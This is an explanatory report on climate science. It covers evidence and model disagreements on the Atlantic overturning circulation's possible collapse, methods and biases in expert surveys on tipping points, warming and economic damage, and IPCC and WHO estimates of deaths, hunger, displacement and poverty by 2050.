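Direct measurements cannot yet settle how much the AMOC will weaken by 2100. At 26°N it weakened by about 1 Sv per decade between 2004 and 2023, with a range of 0.4 to 1.6 Sv. If that trend continued, about 8 Sv would be left in 2100, but the range is 3 to 13 Sv, which is consistent with both Bonan and Portmann. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, a recent modelling paper, describes the measured trend as only marginally significant. *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution* applies one method to measurements from several latitudes and finds a consistent decline, so a fault in a single set of instruments is a less likely explanation.

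In 2026, researchers from the University of Maryland and the US ocean agency NOAA analysed 70 years of temperature, salinity and density data and 30 years of wind and sea-level data. ESSIC's *A Critical Ocean Current for Climate Regulation Is More Resilient Than Expected* reports that average current speeds in the upper ocean fell by less than 10–15% over 30 years, and that the boundary between warm and cold water moved by at most 3° of latitude over 70 years. The researchers consider a collapse this century unlikely but do not rule it out.

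This is good evidence that nothing drastic has happened yet, but it does little to show what will happen later. Drijfhout and colleagues found that the measured decline since 2004 closely matches the decline over the same years in the simulations in which the AMOC eventually shut down. The modest slowdown so far is therefore consistent with either a resilient AMOC or a later shutdown.

Researchers disagree about whether the AMOC has weakened since the mid-20th century. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in the preprint *The AMOC is weakening*, argue that it has, although no single record proves it. In reply to a critical referee, Rahmstorf gave the example of three independent records that each suggest a 75% chance of weakening, which together give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. A second referee liked the idea but recommended rejection because they had left out contrary studies and had not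 shown that their records were independent. If all three records shared the same errors, the combined probability would still be 75%.

### What counts as a collapse

| Study | Simulations | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 34 models, carbon dioxide quadrupled at once | Flow below 6 Sv | 20–81% weaker after 90 years; collapse this century "unlikely" |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | Ten models run beyond 2100, others judged by their flow in 2100 | Flow below 6 Sv at its old depth, and below 2.5 Sv under the surface layer | Eventual shutdown in 25%, 37% or 70% of models (low, intermediate, very high emissions) |
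| van Westen and colleagues (2025) | Several model runs | Start of a nearly irreversible decline | As early as 2063 with intermediate emissions |
| Bonan and colleagues | Models corrected for density and depth | Weakening by 2100 | 18–43% |
| Portmann and colleagues | Models corrected for several observations, SSP2-4.5 | Weakening by 2100 | 51 ± 8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions and dates. Baker and colleagues first described a collapse as a flow of zero or a reversal, but a later correction specified that, in their conclusion about this century, it meant a flow below 6 Sv. An 81% loss leaves less than 6 Sv unless the flow started above about 31 Sv, and the models that Drijfhout and colleagues extended started at 14–26 Sv. By the corrected definition, then, the AMOC had probably collapsed in at least one of the models in which it "continued".

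Some water keeps moving in Drijfhout's shutdowns too, mostly in a shallow, wind-driven flow in the top 200 metres, but the heat carried north at 26°N falls to 20–40% of today's value. Someone who defines collapse as zero flow would say that the AMOC had survived, but people living with the loss of heat in Norway would probably disagree. When Baker's paper came out, Stefan Rahmstorf (2025) complained in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* that the paper's title and the press releases from *Nature* and the Met Office were confusing. Scientific American's *Crucial Ocean-Current System Is Safe from Climate Collapse* is an example of what he was worried about, although the article also quotes Baker saying "Unlikely isn't impossible".

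The AMOC could also shut down without passing a tipping point. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer*, the circulation declines in step with warming in many models, and in the more sensitive ones it can lose 80% of its strength without crossing any threshold. Whether it has tipped makes little difference to people living through the shutdown, but it is very important for a government that plans to overshoot a temperature target, because an AMOC that has not tipped should recover as the planet cools. Niklas Boers, one of the critics of the 2065 estimate, told Keating that defining a shutdown by a limit in sverdrups is a matter of convention and does not show whether the circulation can recover.

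Scientists still disagree about how much weaker the AMOC will be in 2100, whether it has a threshold near 2.5 °C of warming, and whether it would recover from crossing one.

### How a 51% weakening became a 51% chance

Several news outlets misreported Portmann's study when it appeared in April 2026. The study estimated how much the AMOC would slow, not how likely a slowdown was. CNN correctly reported a slowdown of more than 50%, but Channel 4 News reported that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown by the end of the century at over 50%. A summary in The Independent called a collapse "almost inevitable", which the study did not show, because it ended at 2100 with the AMOC still running. David Armstrong McKay, who led the 2022 synthesis, compared these reports for climatetippingpoints.info.

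The mistake was easy to make because another figure of about 50% was also being quoted. Rahmstorf, who did not co-write Portmann's study, told The Guardian that the chance of a shutdown was "more than 50%". This was his own judgement, based on Portmann's result and on Drijfhout's study, which he did co-write. Armstrong McKay suggests one way to reach this figure. If emissions are heading somewhere between the intermediate and very high scenarios, the circulation shuts down in 37% to 70% of models, with a midpoint of about 54%.

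That figure covers a shutdown at any time in the next few centuries, not just by 2100. It also assumes higher emissions than current policies imply. Going from 37% to above 50% requires a further reason. One possible reason is Portmann's finding that the models with larger declines fit observations better. Rahmstorf gives another in a statement from PIK, the Potsdam Institute where he works. He says the models may understate the risk because they leave out Greenland's melt. The meltwater studies described earlier found only a small effect by 2100, but a larger one afterwards. "More than 50%" is a defensible opinion, but nobody has calculated it.

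In The Maritime Executive's *Collapse of Key Atlantic Ocean Current May Begin as Early as 2060*, René van Westen put the risk of a tipping point by 2100 at over 50% under intermediate emissions and over 90% under high emissions. He was referring to the point at which deep mixing stops, which would come decades before a shutdown.

### Why a share of models is not a probability

Many climate models share code, and some are versions of one another, so the share of models in which the circulation shuts down is not a reliable estimate of the probability of a shutdown. That share depends on how related models are counted. Suppose the circulation shuts down in 11 of 30 models, or 37%, and five of those 11 are closely related. Counting the five as one model lowers the share to 7 of 26, or 27%.

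The answer also changes if we count runs instead of models. In one model, the circulation shut down in 2 of 14 intermediate runs, which a count of models could treat as a collapse, no collapse, or one-seventh of a collapse.

The larger problem is that all the models could be wrong in the same way. McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, compared simulations of the 20th century with direct measurements and indirect reconstructions of the AMOC. The simulated and observed trends differed in size, and often in whether the AMOC was strengthening or weakening. The salinity error makes many models too stable, but Drijfhout and colleagues add that an excessive response to air pollution may make them too sensitive to cleaner air in future. They say they cannot tell whether their shares are too high or too low.

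The AMOC still looks unlikely to finish shutting down before 2100, because even most simulations in which it shuts down take longer than that. The chance that it will be on its way to a shutdown by then is far less certain. Under current policies, a probability from about 10% to somewhat over 50% seems defensible, with Bonan's result pointing to the lower end and Portmann's to the upper.

### An assessment written with AI

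In late 2025, 13 climate scientists tested whether a tool built on Google's Gemini could help them assess this literature. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work took them about 46 hours in total, compared with the 100–200 that participants thought it would normally take. The scientists wrote more than half of the final content and removed a claim of "full scientific consensus" that the AMOC had weakened. They concluded that the AMOC is very likely to weaken further this century and very unlikely to collapse abruptly before 2100, with low confidence in the timing. They credit the "very unlikely" to the IPCC's AR6, but it comes from earlier IPCC reports. Their final reference list also omits the 2025 projections by Baker, Bonan and Drijfhout, so the assessment adds little to the dispute over what happens after 2100.

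### What a shutdown would do, and when

A collapse would deprive northern Europe of much of the heat that the ocean now brings it. In a 2025 study reported by Keating, a full collapse under intermediate emissions brought cold extremes approaching −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo, as sea ice spread towards northern Europe in winter. Under very high emissions, greenhouse warming would outweigh the cooling. Southern Europe would become drier. In Great Britain, the share of land suitable for crops could fall from 32% to 7%, according to modelling cited by Buck and colleagues. Irrigation could offset some of that loss, but the cost might be prohibitive.

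The tropics might suffer more, because far more people there depend on rain for farming. With less heat moving north, the tropical rain belt shifts south. Buck and colleagues cite a comparison of several models in which a collapse cuts annual rainfall by about 29% in the West African monsoon region and 19% in the Indian one.

Weakening alone is enough to raise sea level, so this harm would come before those of a full collapse. A slower AMOC lets water pile up along the North American coast, which could add 15–20 cm to sea level rise on the US East Coast by 2100. A temporary 30% weakening in 2009–10 helped raise the sea north of New York City by 128 mm within two years.

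The other effects depend on when a shutdown starts and how long it takes. Drijfhout and colleagues estimate that the transition takes 50–100 years, so a shutdown that began in 2063 would finish between about 2113 and 2163. It could take much longer, since Kim and colleagues, cited by Buck and colleagues, found delays of up to 1,300 years between crossing the threshold and the collapse when the supply of fresh water changed over time. But part of the cooling could come sooner. If deep mixing south of Greenland stopped around 2050, as it does in many models, the northern Atlantic would cool rapidly and Europe's weather would change, even if the AMOC never shut down.

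Governments have responded unevenly. In 2024 a British minister told parliament that the government had "not assessed the effect" of a slowing or collapse, though it was monitoring the research. In November 2025 Iceland's climate minister said the country had formally designated a potential collapse a national security concern.

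## What do climate experts say when surveyed about 2040 and 2100?

Researchers sometimes ask specialists how likely the AMOC is to shut down, or another system to tip, because counting the climate models that show this happening does not give a probability. Some of the resulting surveys are about whether parts of the climate system will tip or melt, others about how warm the world will get, and others about how much damage warming will do, though people often quote them together as if they all measured the same thing. These questions call for different knowledge. A glaciologist may know little about economics or about energy policy, which largely determines future warming.

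### How an expert elicitation works

An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, whereas a poll counts opinions. The organisers define an event or quantity exactly and ask each specialist privately for a range. They then show everyone the combined results and let them revise their answers. They also try to counter overconfidence, for example by asking for the ends of the range before the best guess. *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (2022), a review by the philosophers Lam and Majszak, describes an elicitation on tipping points in which the organisers told participants to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their answers, to get them to give wider ranges.

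The organisers then have to combine the answers. A simple average gives badly overconfident experts the same weight as everyone else. The main alternative is to test the experts first on questions from their own field whose answers the organisers can look up. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) explains this method using a 2018 elicitation about ice sheets.

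For each of the 16 test questions in that elicitation, the experts gave a middle value and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer. Someone who judges uncertainty well should give ranges that miss the true answer about one or two times in 16. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. The scores below assume the true answers are spread evenly above and below the expert's middle values.

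| Ranges that missed, out of 16 | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.001 |

Experts whose accuracy score was below 0.01 got no weight, which left eight of the 22. For those eight, the organisers multiplied the accuracy score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. They included informativeness because anyone can be right by giving a range too wide to be useful. Accuracy differed far more between experts than informativeness did, so it largely determined the weights.

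Experts who score well on questions with known answers may still misjudge a collapse that nobody has observed. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises this problem, and adds that experts have been overconfident even about physical constants such as the speed of light. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* shows that estimates of extreme sea level rise also depend considerably on the shape of the curve that analysts fit to the experts' ranges.

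### Tipping points and ice sheets

*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known survey of experts on tipping points, but its data are now about 20 years old. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists responded, and 43 of them gave probabilities. They considered five events: a near-shutdown of the AMOC, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions. For each event, they estimated the chance that warming up to 2200 would push the system past its tipping point, even if the resulting change took much longer.

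Because the evidence was limited, each scientist gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. A third of these ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points. Kriegler and colleagues then calculated a lower bound for the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. One calculation gave equal weight to the experts who knew each system best, and the other used the weights, within set limits, that produced the lowest result.

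| Warming above the 2000 level | Approximate warming above 1850–1900 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | Below 2.6 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 2.6–4.6 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | Above 4.6 °C | 69% | 56% |

The 16% is the minimum chance of a tipping point, and the corresponding upper bound was close to 100%. The estimate of about 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies falls just inside the middle row.

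Scientists now see more danger at lower temperatures. For the lowest band of warming, 71% of the answers in Kriegler's survey gave zero as the lower bound on the probability of tipping. In February 2026, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research announced a study in which up to eight tipping points could be reached below 2 °C (*Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks*, 2026).

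There seems to be no newer expert elicitation of tipping probabilities, and recent figures that look similar come from calculations. Mühlhaus, Steinert and Wunderling (2026), in *Observationally constrained climate sensitivity implies high climate tipping risk*, put the long-term risk of tipping at 75% or more at today's carbon dioxide concentration, if climate sensitivity is at least 2.9 °C. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* uses 11,000 versions of a model of four linked systems and counts how often at least one tips. Such calculations can also depend on expert opinion. Lam and Majszak note that a 2021 model of tipping cascades took the strength of the links between systems from Kriegler's survey, so its results partly reflect opinions from 2005 and 2006.

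The 2018 ice-sheet elicitation was about centimetres of sea level, which people can measure, instead of tipping points. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, invited 31 specialists to workshops in Washington and near London. Four could not come and five did not want to. The other 22 estimated how much ice Greenland and Antarctica would lose if warming reached 2 °C or 5 °C in 2100 and then stopped. The researchers added other causes of sea level rise, such as the expansion of warmer water, to get these totals:

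| Year | Rise since 2000 on the 2 °C path | Rise since 2000 on the 5 °C path |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 30 cm (16–49 cm) | 34 cm (21–61 cm) |
| 2100 | 69 cm (36–126 cm) | 111 cm (62–238 cm) |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. The two paths hardly differ by 2050, so uncertainty about emissions matters little for a mid-century sea level forecast.

The specialists also estimated how likely bad outcomes are to occur together. For instance, if surface melting in Greenland is extremely high, the flow of ice into the sea may be too. Including such links raised the estimates by about 15%.

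Bamber and colleagues advised coastal planners to consider sea-level rise of more than two metres by 2100. That figure is from the upper end of their estimates for 5 °C of warming by 2100, which is now well above what current policies imply. The high estimates probably also reflected the proposal about collapsing ice cliffs described earlier, which newer research has made less alarming for West Antarctica. Repeating the exercise today would probably lower the upper end, but that is a guess, and new research in the six years before the 2018 workshops had made specialists less certain about future ice loss.

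### How warm scientists expect the world to get

The main surveys of expected warming poll scientists who work on IPCC reports. They include no test questions and don't weight answers by skill. For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024), Wynes, Davis and colleagues contacted 909 IPCC authors in late 2022, and 211 replied. The median estimate of maximum warming by 2100 was 2.7 °C, and 86% of respondents expected more than 2 °C. The Guardian contacted 843 leading IPCC scientists in 2024 and received 380 replies, according to the International Environment Forum's summary, *Climate Scientists View the Future* (2024). Of those respondents, 77% expected warming of at least 2.5 °C.

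Both results are close to the warming expected under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's estimate was 2.7 °C when Wynes and colleagues did their analysis and is the same now. In 2023, projected warming was about 2.1 °C if governments met every national pledge and target, so most respondents apparently did not expect them to do so. This match does not independently confirm the projections, because the IPCC authors surveyed know them well.

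Some of the answers in Wynes's survey are hard to reconcile. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of reaching 3 °C by 2100, but the IPCC's range for the intermediate scenario implies roughly 30%. The median respondent also expected carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero in 2075, which fits about 2 °C of warming better than 2.7 °C. Wynes and colleagues could not determine why. Some respondents may think that models underestimate warming, or expect little progress on other greenhouse gases. Others may not know when emissions reach net zero in the scenarios, since respondents included specialists in fields ranging from ancient climates to urban planning.

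Wynes and colleagues also asked each scientist to guess the average answer of their peers. As a group, the scientists guessed well about temperature: the median was 2.7 °C for both their own estimates and their guesses about peers. Individually, they tended to assume that others agreed with them. The correlation between a scientist's own estimate and their guess about peers was 0.62 for maximum warming and 0.72 for the chance of reaching 3 °C. Scientists with extreme views therefore thought they were closer to the average than they were. A journalist who asks one scientist what the community expects may mostly hear that scientist's own opinion.

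### How much damage they expect

Economists and climate scientists have answered different questions about damage. In *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, Howard and Sylvan (2021), of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school, asked economists for numerical estimates. The institute ran the survey in February 2021, inviting 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 738 took part.

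The median estimate was that 3 °C of warming by 2075 would leave global GDP 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. This is more than twice the 2.1% loss in DICE, a prominent economic model of climate change. The mean estimate was 8.5%, because a minority expected much larger losses. A 5% loss would not make the average person poorer than today, because in the survey's scenario the world economy is about three and a half times as large in 2075 as in 2025. But 89% of respondents thought climate change would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

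Individual answers can be unreliable. One question asked the economists to estimate the damage in 2025, only four years ahead, at 1.2 °C of warming. Removing only the highest 1% of answers would have left estimates of up to 45% of GDP. Howard and Sylvan note that even an 18% loss would be comparable to the Great Depression, so they removed more of the extreme answers and relied on medians.

The newest expert survey, *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, appeared in February 2026. The University of Exeter's Green Futures Solutions team led it in partnership with the financial think tank Carbon Tracker, with funding from the Aurora Trust. Carbon Tracker's *Key Resources* describes it as building on earlier reports that investors underprice climate damage, so the organisers already had a position on that question.

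The study drew on 68 climate scientists in 12 countries. Common Dreams lists the countries, and none is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The main finding, which has no probability attached, is that the scientists think economic models underestimate damage because they miss extreme weather and shocks that spread from one part of the economy to another, according to the University of Exeter. GDP can also hide deaths and lost ecosystems, according to the report, and can rise after a disaster because rebuilding counts as output.

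It makes no sense to average these two results, because the climate scientists doubt that a percentage of GDP captures the damage at all. But economists and climate scientists agree that some widely used models underestimate the damage.

### Who has asked about 2040?

None of these surveys includes a question about the climate or society in 2040. The closest figures are Bamber's sea level estimates for 2050. Howard and Sylvan also report an estimated 6% GDP loss in 2050, but it assumes 3 °C of warming by then, above the IPCC's very likely range for the intermediate scenario.

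American intelligence agencies did consider 2040, in a National Intelligence Estimate published in October 2021. They assessed how climate change will affect US national security and attached confidence levels to their judgements. As in IPCC reports, these levels are ratings of the evidence, not of the chance of a disaster.

The World Economic Forum surveys people in business, government and universities about global risks over the next ten years. Extreme weather was the most severe long-term risk in its 2026 report, for the third year in a row, according to a headline in Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume*. The ten-year period ends in 2036, four years before 2040.

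A ranking like this orders risks by how severe respondents think they are, but doesn't give their probabilities. If respondents score extreme weather at 6 out of 7 for severity and every other risk at 5 or less, extreme weather ranks first whether its chance of killing a million people in a year is 20% or 0.2%. The category is also too broad to have a useful probability, because some extreme weather happens every year.

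### How far to trust the answers

| Survey | When experts answered | Participants | Subject | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegler and colleagues | 2005–06 | 52, of whom 43 gave probabilities | Triggering of five large changes | 2200 |
| Bamber and colleagues | 2018 | 22 of 31 invited (71%) | Sea level rise from ice sheets | 2050 to 2300 |
| Howard and Sylvan | February 2021 | 738 of 2,169 (34%) | Economic damage | 2025 to 2220 |
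| Wynes and colleagues | Late 2022 | 211 of 909 (23%) | Warming and emissions | 2050 and 2100 |
| The Guardian | 2024 | 380 of 843 (45%) | Warming | This century |
| Exeter and Carbon Tracker | Published February 2026 | 68 | Flaws in economic models | Levels of warming, not years |

The results may be skewed by self-selection, because people who worry most about climate change may be the most willing to answer. In Wynes's survey, 181 of the 909 scientists contacted said they expected more than 2 °C of warming. The true share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the scientists who didn't respond agreed, to 97%, if all of them did. It is probably close to the reported 86%, since the Guardian's poll had about twice the response rate and similar results. Wynes and colleagues also adjusted their sample to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and working group, and the averages barely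 changed, but that adjustment cannot correct for differences in how worried people are.

Howard and Sylvan found no sign that economists who answered late, after reminders, gave different estimates. But only 212 to 342 people answered each forecasting question, or 10–16% of those invited, so the damage figures are based on answers from fewer than half of the 738 participants.

Refusals can distort elicitations more directly. Four of the 22 scientists who considered the AMOC in Kriegler's survey thought it inappropriate to give a probability, and one recorded reason was that a collapse was remote. Leaving out people who refuse for that reason makes the average probability higher than if they had given a low number. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* notes that many climate experts also refuse to join Delphi surveys, in which participants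 answer in several rounds.

Some respondents to Wynes's survey thought "maximum warming by 2100" meant the highest conceivable temperature, but the researchers wanted a best estimate of the peak. They removed two clear cases, and the answers about 3 °C suggest that most respondents understood the question. Vaguer predictions are harder to check. The Daily Climate's *Global warming predictions exceed critical 1.5C threshold* quotes one scientist from the Guardian's survey who expected "major societal disruption within the next five years". Nobody will be able to say in 2029 whether that was right, because "major" isn't defined.

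Experts' answers varied with their field of research. Howard and Sylvan's respondents thought that cutting emissions would cost more than the IPCC estimates, but those who had published on cutting emissions, or had several relevant papers, gave lower figures, closer to the IPCC's. In Wynes's survey, scientists who study the impacts of climate change put the chance of reaching 3 °C at 60%, while those who study ways to cut emissions put it at 40%. Perhaps each group thinks most readily of the evidence it works with.

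The scientists in the Exeter study were reluctant to comment outside their disciplines, according to Net Zero Investor. That caution is sensible, and it is a reason to give their views on extreme weather more weight than their views on how economies respond to it.

**Shared sources of error.** Averaging many opinions cancels out mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of

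σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If experts' errors are independent, the average of 22 experts has a typical error 21% as large as one expert's, and the average of 738 has one 4% as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the figures are 72% and 71%, so adding 716 experts barely reduces the error.

Climate experts probably make correlated errors, because they read the same papers and learn from the same models. Lam and Majszak describe a loop in which experts' judgement shapes the models and the models shape experts' judgement. This can make everyone too confident. The proposal about ice cliffs may have raised many estimates at once in 2018. So a new survey of several thousand climate scientists would show more precisely what they believe, but might not make the probability of a collapse much clearer.

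## What does the assessed science expect for people by 2050?

Scientists agree strongly that people are warming the climate and that further warming will bring more extreme heat, heavier downpours and higher seas. They agree much less about how many people will die, move or lose income, because that also depends on wealth, health care, government and where people live. There is little assessed research on whether several of these harms together could cause whole societies to collapse, and no agreed estimate of the risk.

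The confidence ratings in the IPCC's *Technical Summary* of climate impacts, part of AR6, reflect this. The IPCC has high confidence in its projections for hunger and coastal exposure but only medium confidence in those for water scarcity. Its only high-confidence finding on global economic damage is that the estimates vary too widely to give a robust range. It found too little evidence to attribute armed conflict to human-caused climate change.

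The IPCC has high confidence that risks up to 2040 will depend more on changes in people's exposure and vulnerability than on which emissions scenario the world follows. Forecasts of harm around mid-century therefore depend largely on how economies and societies develop.

### What the numbers count

Suppose 10,000 people live on a flood plain, where floods used to kill two of them in an average year and a warmer climate raises that to three. Exposure is 10,000 people, whether or not a flood harms them. The extra harm from climate change is one death a year, and the absolute toll is three. If better warnings then halve the deaths, the absolute toll falls to 1.5, lower than before the climate warmed. Climate change still adds half a death a year, because with the same warnings and no warming the toll would be one.

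People often quote these three kinds of figure as if they were interchangeable. The main mid-century estimates include all of them:

| Subject | Estimate | Scenario | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from five causes | About 250,000 a year, 2030–2050 | Medium-high emissions | Extra harm |
| Hunger | 8–80 million people around 2050 | One emissions path, two levels of development | Extra harm |
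| Water scarcity | 0.8–3 billion people | 2 °C of warming | Exposure |
| Coastal hazards | More than 1 billion people by 2050 | Depends on development and adaptation | Exposure |
| Displacement | 31–143 million people by 2050 | Several | Extra harm, in three regions |
| Extreme poverty | 122 million more people by 2030 | High inequality (SSP4) | Absolute trend |
| Income | No agreed range | Several | Extra harm |

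### Heat and health

The estimate of 250,000 deaths comes from the World Health Organization's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change on selected causes* (2014). The study first projected deaths from each cause, assuming that economies and medicine would keep improving. It then compared a future with medium-high emissions to an otherwise identical one with the climate of 1961–1990. The estimate is the number of extra deaths per year in the future with medium-high emissions.

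| Cause | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Undernutrition, children under 5 | 95,000 | 85,000 |
| Malaria | 60,000 | 33,000 |
| Diarrhoea, children under 15 | 48,000 | 33,000 |
| Heat, people over 65 | 38,000 | 95,000 |
| Dengue | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 241,000 | 245,000 |

About 60 million people die each year, so 250,000 deaths a year is roughly 0.4% of the total. Over the 21 years from 2030 to 2050, that adds up to more than five million people, many of them young children in Africa and South Asia.

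The total is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. For undernutrition in 2050, the range within one standard deviation of the central estimate runs from 29,000 fewer deaths to 164,000 more. The heat estimate applies Japan's relationship between temperature and deaths to the whole world, and assumes that people adapt halfway to the new temperatures. Without that adaptation, the 2030 figure would be 65,000 instead of 38,000. The regional malaria figures look especially unreliable. Central Africa accounts for 94% of the extra malaria deaths in 2030 and none in 2050, while eastern Africa's share rises from almost nothing to about two-thirds.

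The WHO researchers stressed that they were not predicting the overall effect of climate change on health. They could not model deaths from river floods, major heatwaves, water scarcity or economic damage, and they left out war and migration. They modelled coastal flooding but thought the results too uncertain to include in the total. They also left out the lives that milder winters would save, because they expected more frequent extreme heat to greatly outweigh this benefit. Most of the omissions make the estimate too low, but nobody knows by how much.

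The WHO and the UN still use this figure. The WHO's *Climate change* (2023) says it covers four causes "alone". The UN's *Health FastFacts* (2025) suggests that avoiding the worst climate impacts could help prevent 250,000 deaths a year. That is misleading, because the figure is measured against the climate of 1961–1990, and much of the warming it counts has already happened. According to the original study, the choice of emissions scenario also makes little difference for the next few decades. Before 2050, better nutrition, clean water and malaria control could probably prevent more of these deaths than emissions cuts.

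Emissions matter far more for deaths after 2050. The IPCC cites a projection of more than nine million climate-related deaths a year by the end of the century under high emissions, even after allowing for economic development and adaptation. This projection and the WHO's figure come from separate calculations, so the difference between them does not measure how much deaths would rise after 2050.

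Exposure to heat grows much faster than the estimated death toll. The IPCC projects that African cities will have 45 billion person-days of extreme heat a year by the 2060s, up from 2 billion around 1985–2005, with 1.7 °C of warming and low population growth. A person-day is one person experiencing one very hot day, so the total also rises as cities grow, and it does not measure how many people would fall ill.

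### Food, water and coasts

The estimate of 8 to 80 million more people at risk of hunger assumes the same path of greenhouse gases at both ends of the range. The low end assumes a world with falling inequality and good public services, while the high end assumes a poor and divided one. The tenfold difference therefore comes from development alone. The IPCC expects most of the additional hunger in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Central America.

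Extra carbon dioxide helps many crops grow but reduces the density of some nutrients in them, so people can eat enough calories and still be malnourished. The IPCC has medium confidence that crop losses will increasingly hit several major food-producing regions at once. In a year when that happens, hunger could be much higher than the average projected for the 2050s.

The figure of up to 3 billion people facing water scarcity at 2 °C combines different levels of scarcity, so it is not a count of people who would run out of drinking water. A rich city with reservoirs and desalination plants can cope with a shortage that would ruin a farming district. A narrower estimate is that severe drought would expose an additional 350 million people in cities to water scarcity at 1.5 °C of warming, and 411 million at 2 °C. The difference of about 60 million is much smaller than the uncertainty of ±214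 million in the second figure, and the IPCC has low confidence in both figures.

The IPCC estimates that a 15-centimetre rise from the current sea level would increase the number of people at risk from a once-in-a-century coastal flood by about 20%, if populations and defences stayed as they are. A 75-centimetre rise would double the number. Bamber and colleagues' central estimate for 2050 was 30 centimetres above the level in 2000, and about a third of that rise has already happened. The remaining 20 centimetres would put roughly a quarter more people at risk.

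The IPCC expects the number of people in Africa exposed to sea level rise to grow from 54 million in 2000 to 190–245 million by 2060, mainly because coastal populations will grow. Defences can protect many of them, but some places have few good options. The IPCC has very high confidence that low-lying settlements, small islands and communities in deltas and the Arctic will face severe disruption by 2100, and in many cases as early as 2050.

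### Displacement and poverty

Climate change is projected to displace 31–143 million people by 2050 in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, and Central and South America. This projection covers only movement caused by climate change, so it isn't directly comparable with the more than 20 million people whom weather disasters already displace within their own countries each year. The yearly count covers everyone forced out by storms, floods and other extreme weather, including people who soon return home and people who would have been displaced even without climate change.

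The IPCC expects most climate-related movement to stay within national borders, and most international movement to be between neighbouring countries. It has medium confidence that economic conditions and governance will influence both migration and violent conflict more than climate change will in the near term. Some people will be unable to leave. A drought can wipe out the savings a family would need to move, so migration can be low even where harm is severe.

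The IPCC's clearest poverty figure is for 2030, when it projects that 122 million more people would be in extreme poverty under a scenario of high inequality, up from about 700 million. It is unclear from the wording how much of that increase would be due to climate change. For later decades, the IPCC has high confidence that even low levels of warming will disrupt the livelihoods of tens to hundreds of millions of additional people, though they would not necessarily fall into extreme poverty.

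### How life can improve while climate change makes it worse

Farmers harvested an average of 4.07 tonnes of cereals per hectare worldwide in 2020. If the trend of the past 60 years continues, they will harvest about 5.4 tonnes in 2050. If climate change cut that yield by 10%, they would still harvest nearly 4.9 tonnes, 19% more than in 2020. But the world's population may grow by about 25% over the same period, so higher yields alone would not guarantee more food per person.

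If incomes grew 2% a year, the average person's income would be 64% higher in 2050 than in 2025. If climate change then made 2050 incomes 19% lower than they would otherwise have been, the average would still be 33% higher than in 2025.

Life expectancy can also keep rising if progress against disease prevents more deaths than climate change causes. In the WHO's projections, climate-related deaths from undernutrition and diarrhoea fall between 2030 and 2050 even as the world warms, because far fewer children die of those causes overall. But the researchers assumed development would continue without major interruption until at least mid-century, which they acknowledged was optimistic.

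A rising world average can completely hide losses among people whose lives would hardly have improved even without climate change. For example, if yields on a farmer's degraded land would have risen by 5% without climate change, but climate change makes them 15% lower than that, the farmer ends up with 11% less than today. People most at risk of such losses include small farmers in hot regions, outdoor workers, and those who fish on dying reefs. The IPCC reports that between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

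### Why estimates of lost income differ so much

One reason is that researchers disagree about whether warming causes a single loss of output or slows growth year after year. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without climate change. If warming reduces output by 2% once and growth then continues as before, output in 2050 is 2% lower than it would have been. If warming instead cuts growth to 1.5% a year, output is 12% lower after 25 years and 31% lower after 75. The two cases are hard to tell apart in a few decades of data, because ordinary booms and recessions hide small changes in growth.

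Economists also use different methods. Some look at how output has responded to past weather, some simulate farms, factories and trade, and others combine earlier estimates. The IPCC found that results differ widely within each method as well as between methods. Assumptions about future development and adaptation add more uncertainty, and so does the choice of which harms to count.

In April 2024, *Nature* published a paper, since retracted, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute. According to its press release, quoted in AEI's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), the world economy was already committed to a 19% loss of income by 2050, even with drastic emissions cuts. The paper put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049, Retraction Watch reports in *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). The Network for Greening the Financial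 System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study to update its climate scenarios, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* describes.

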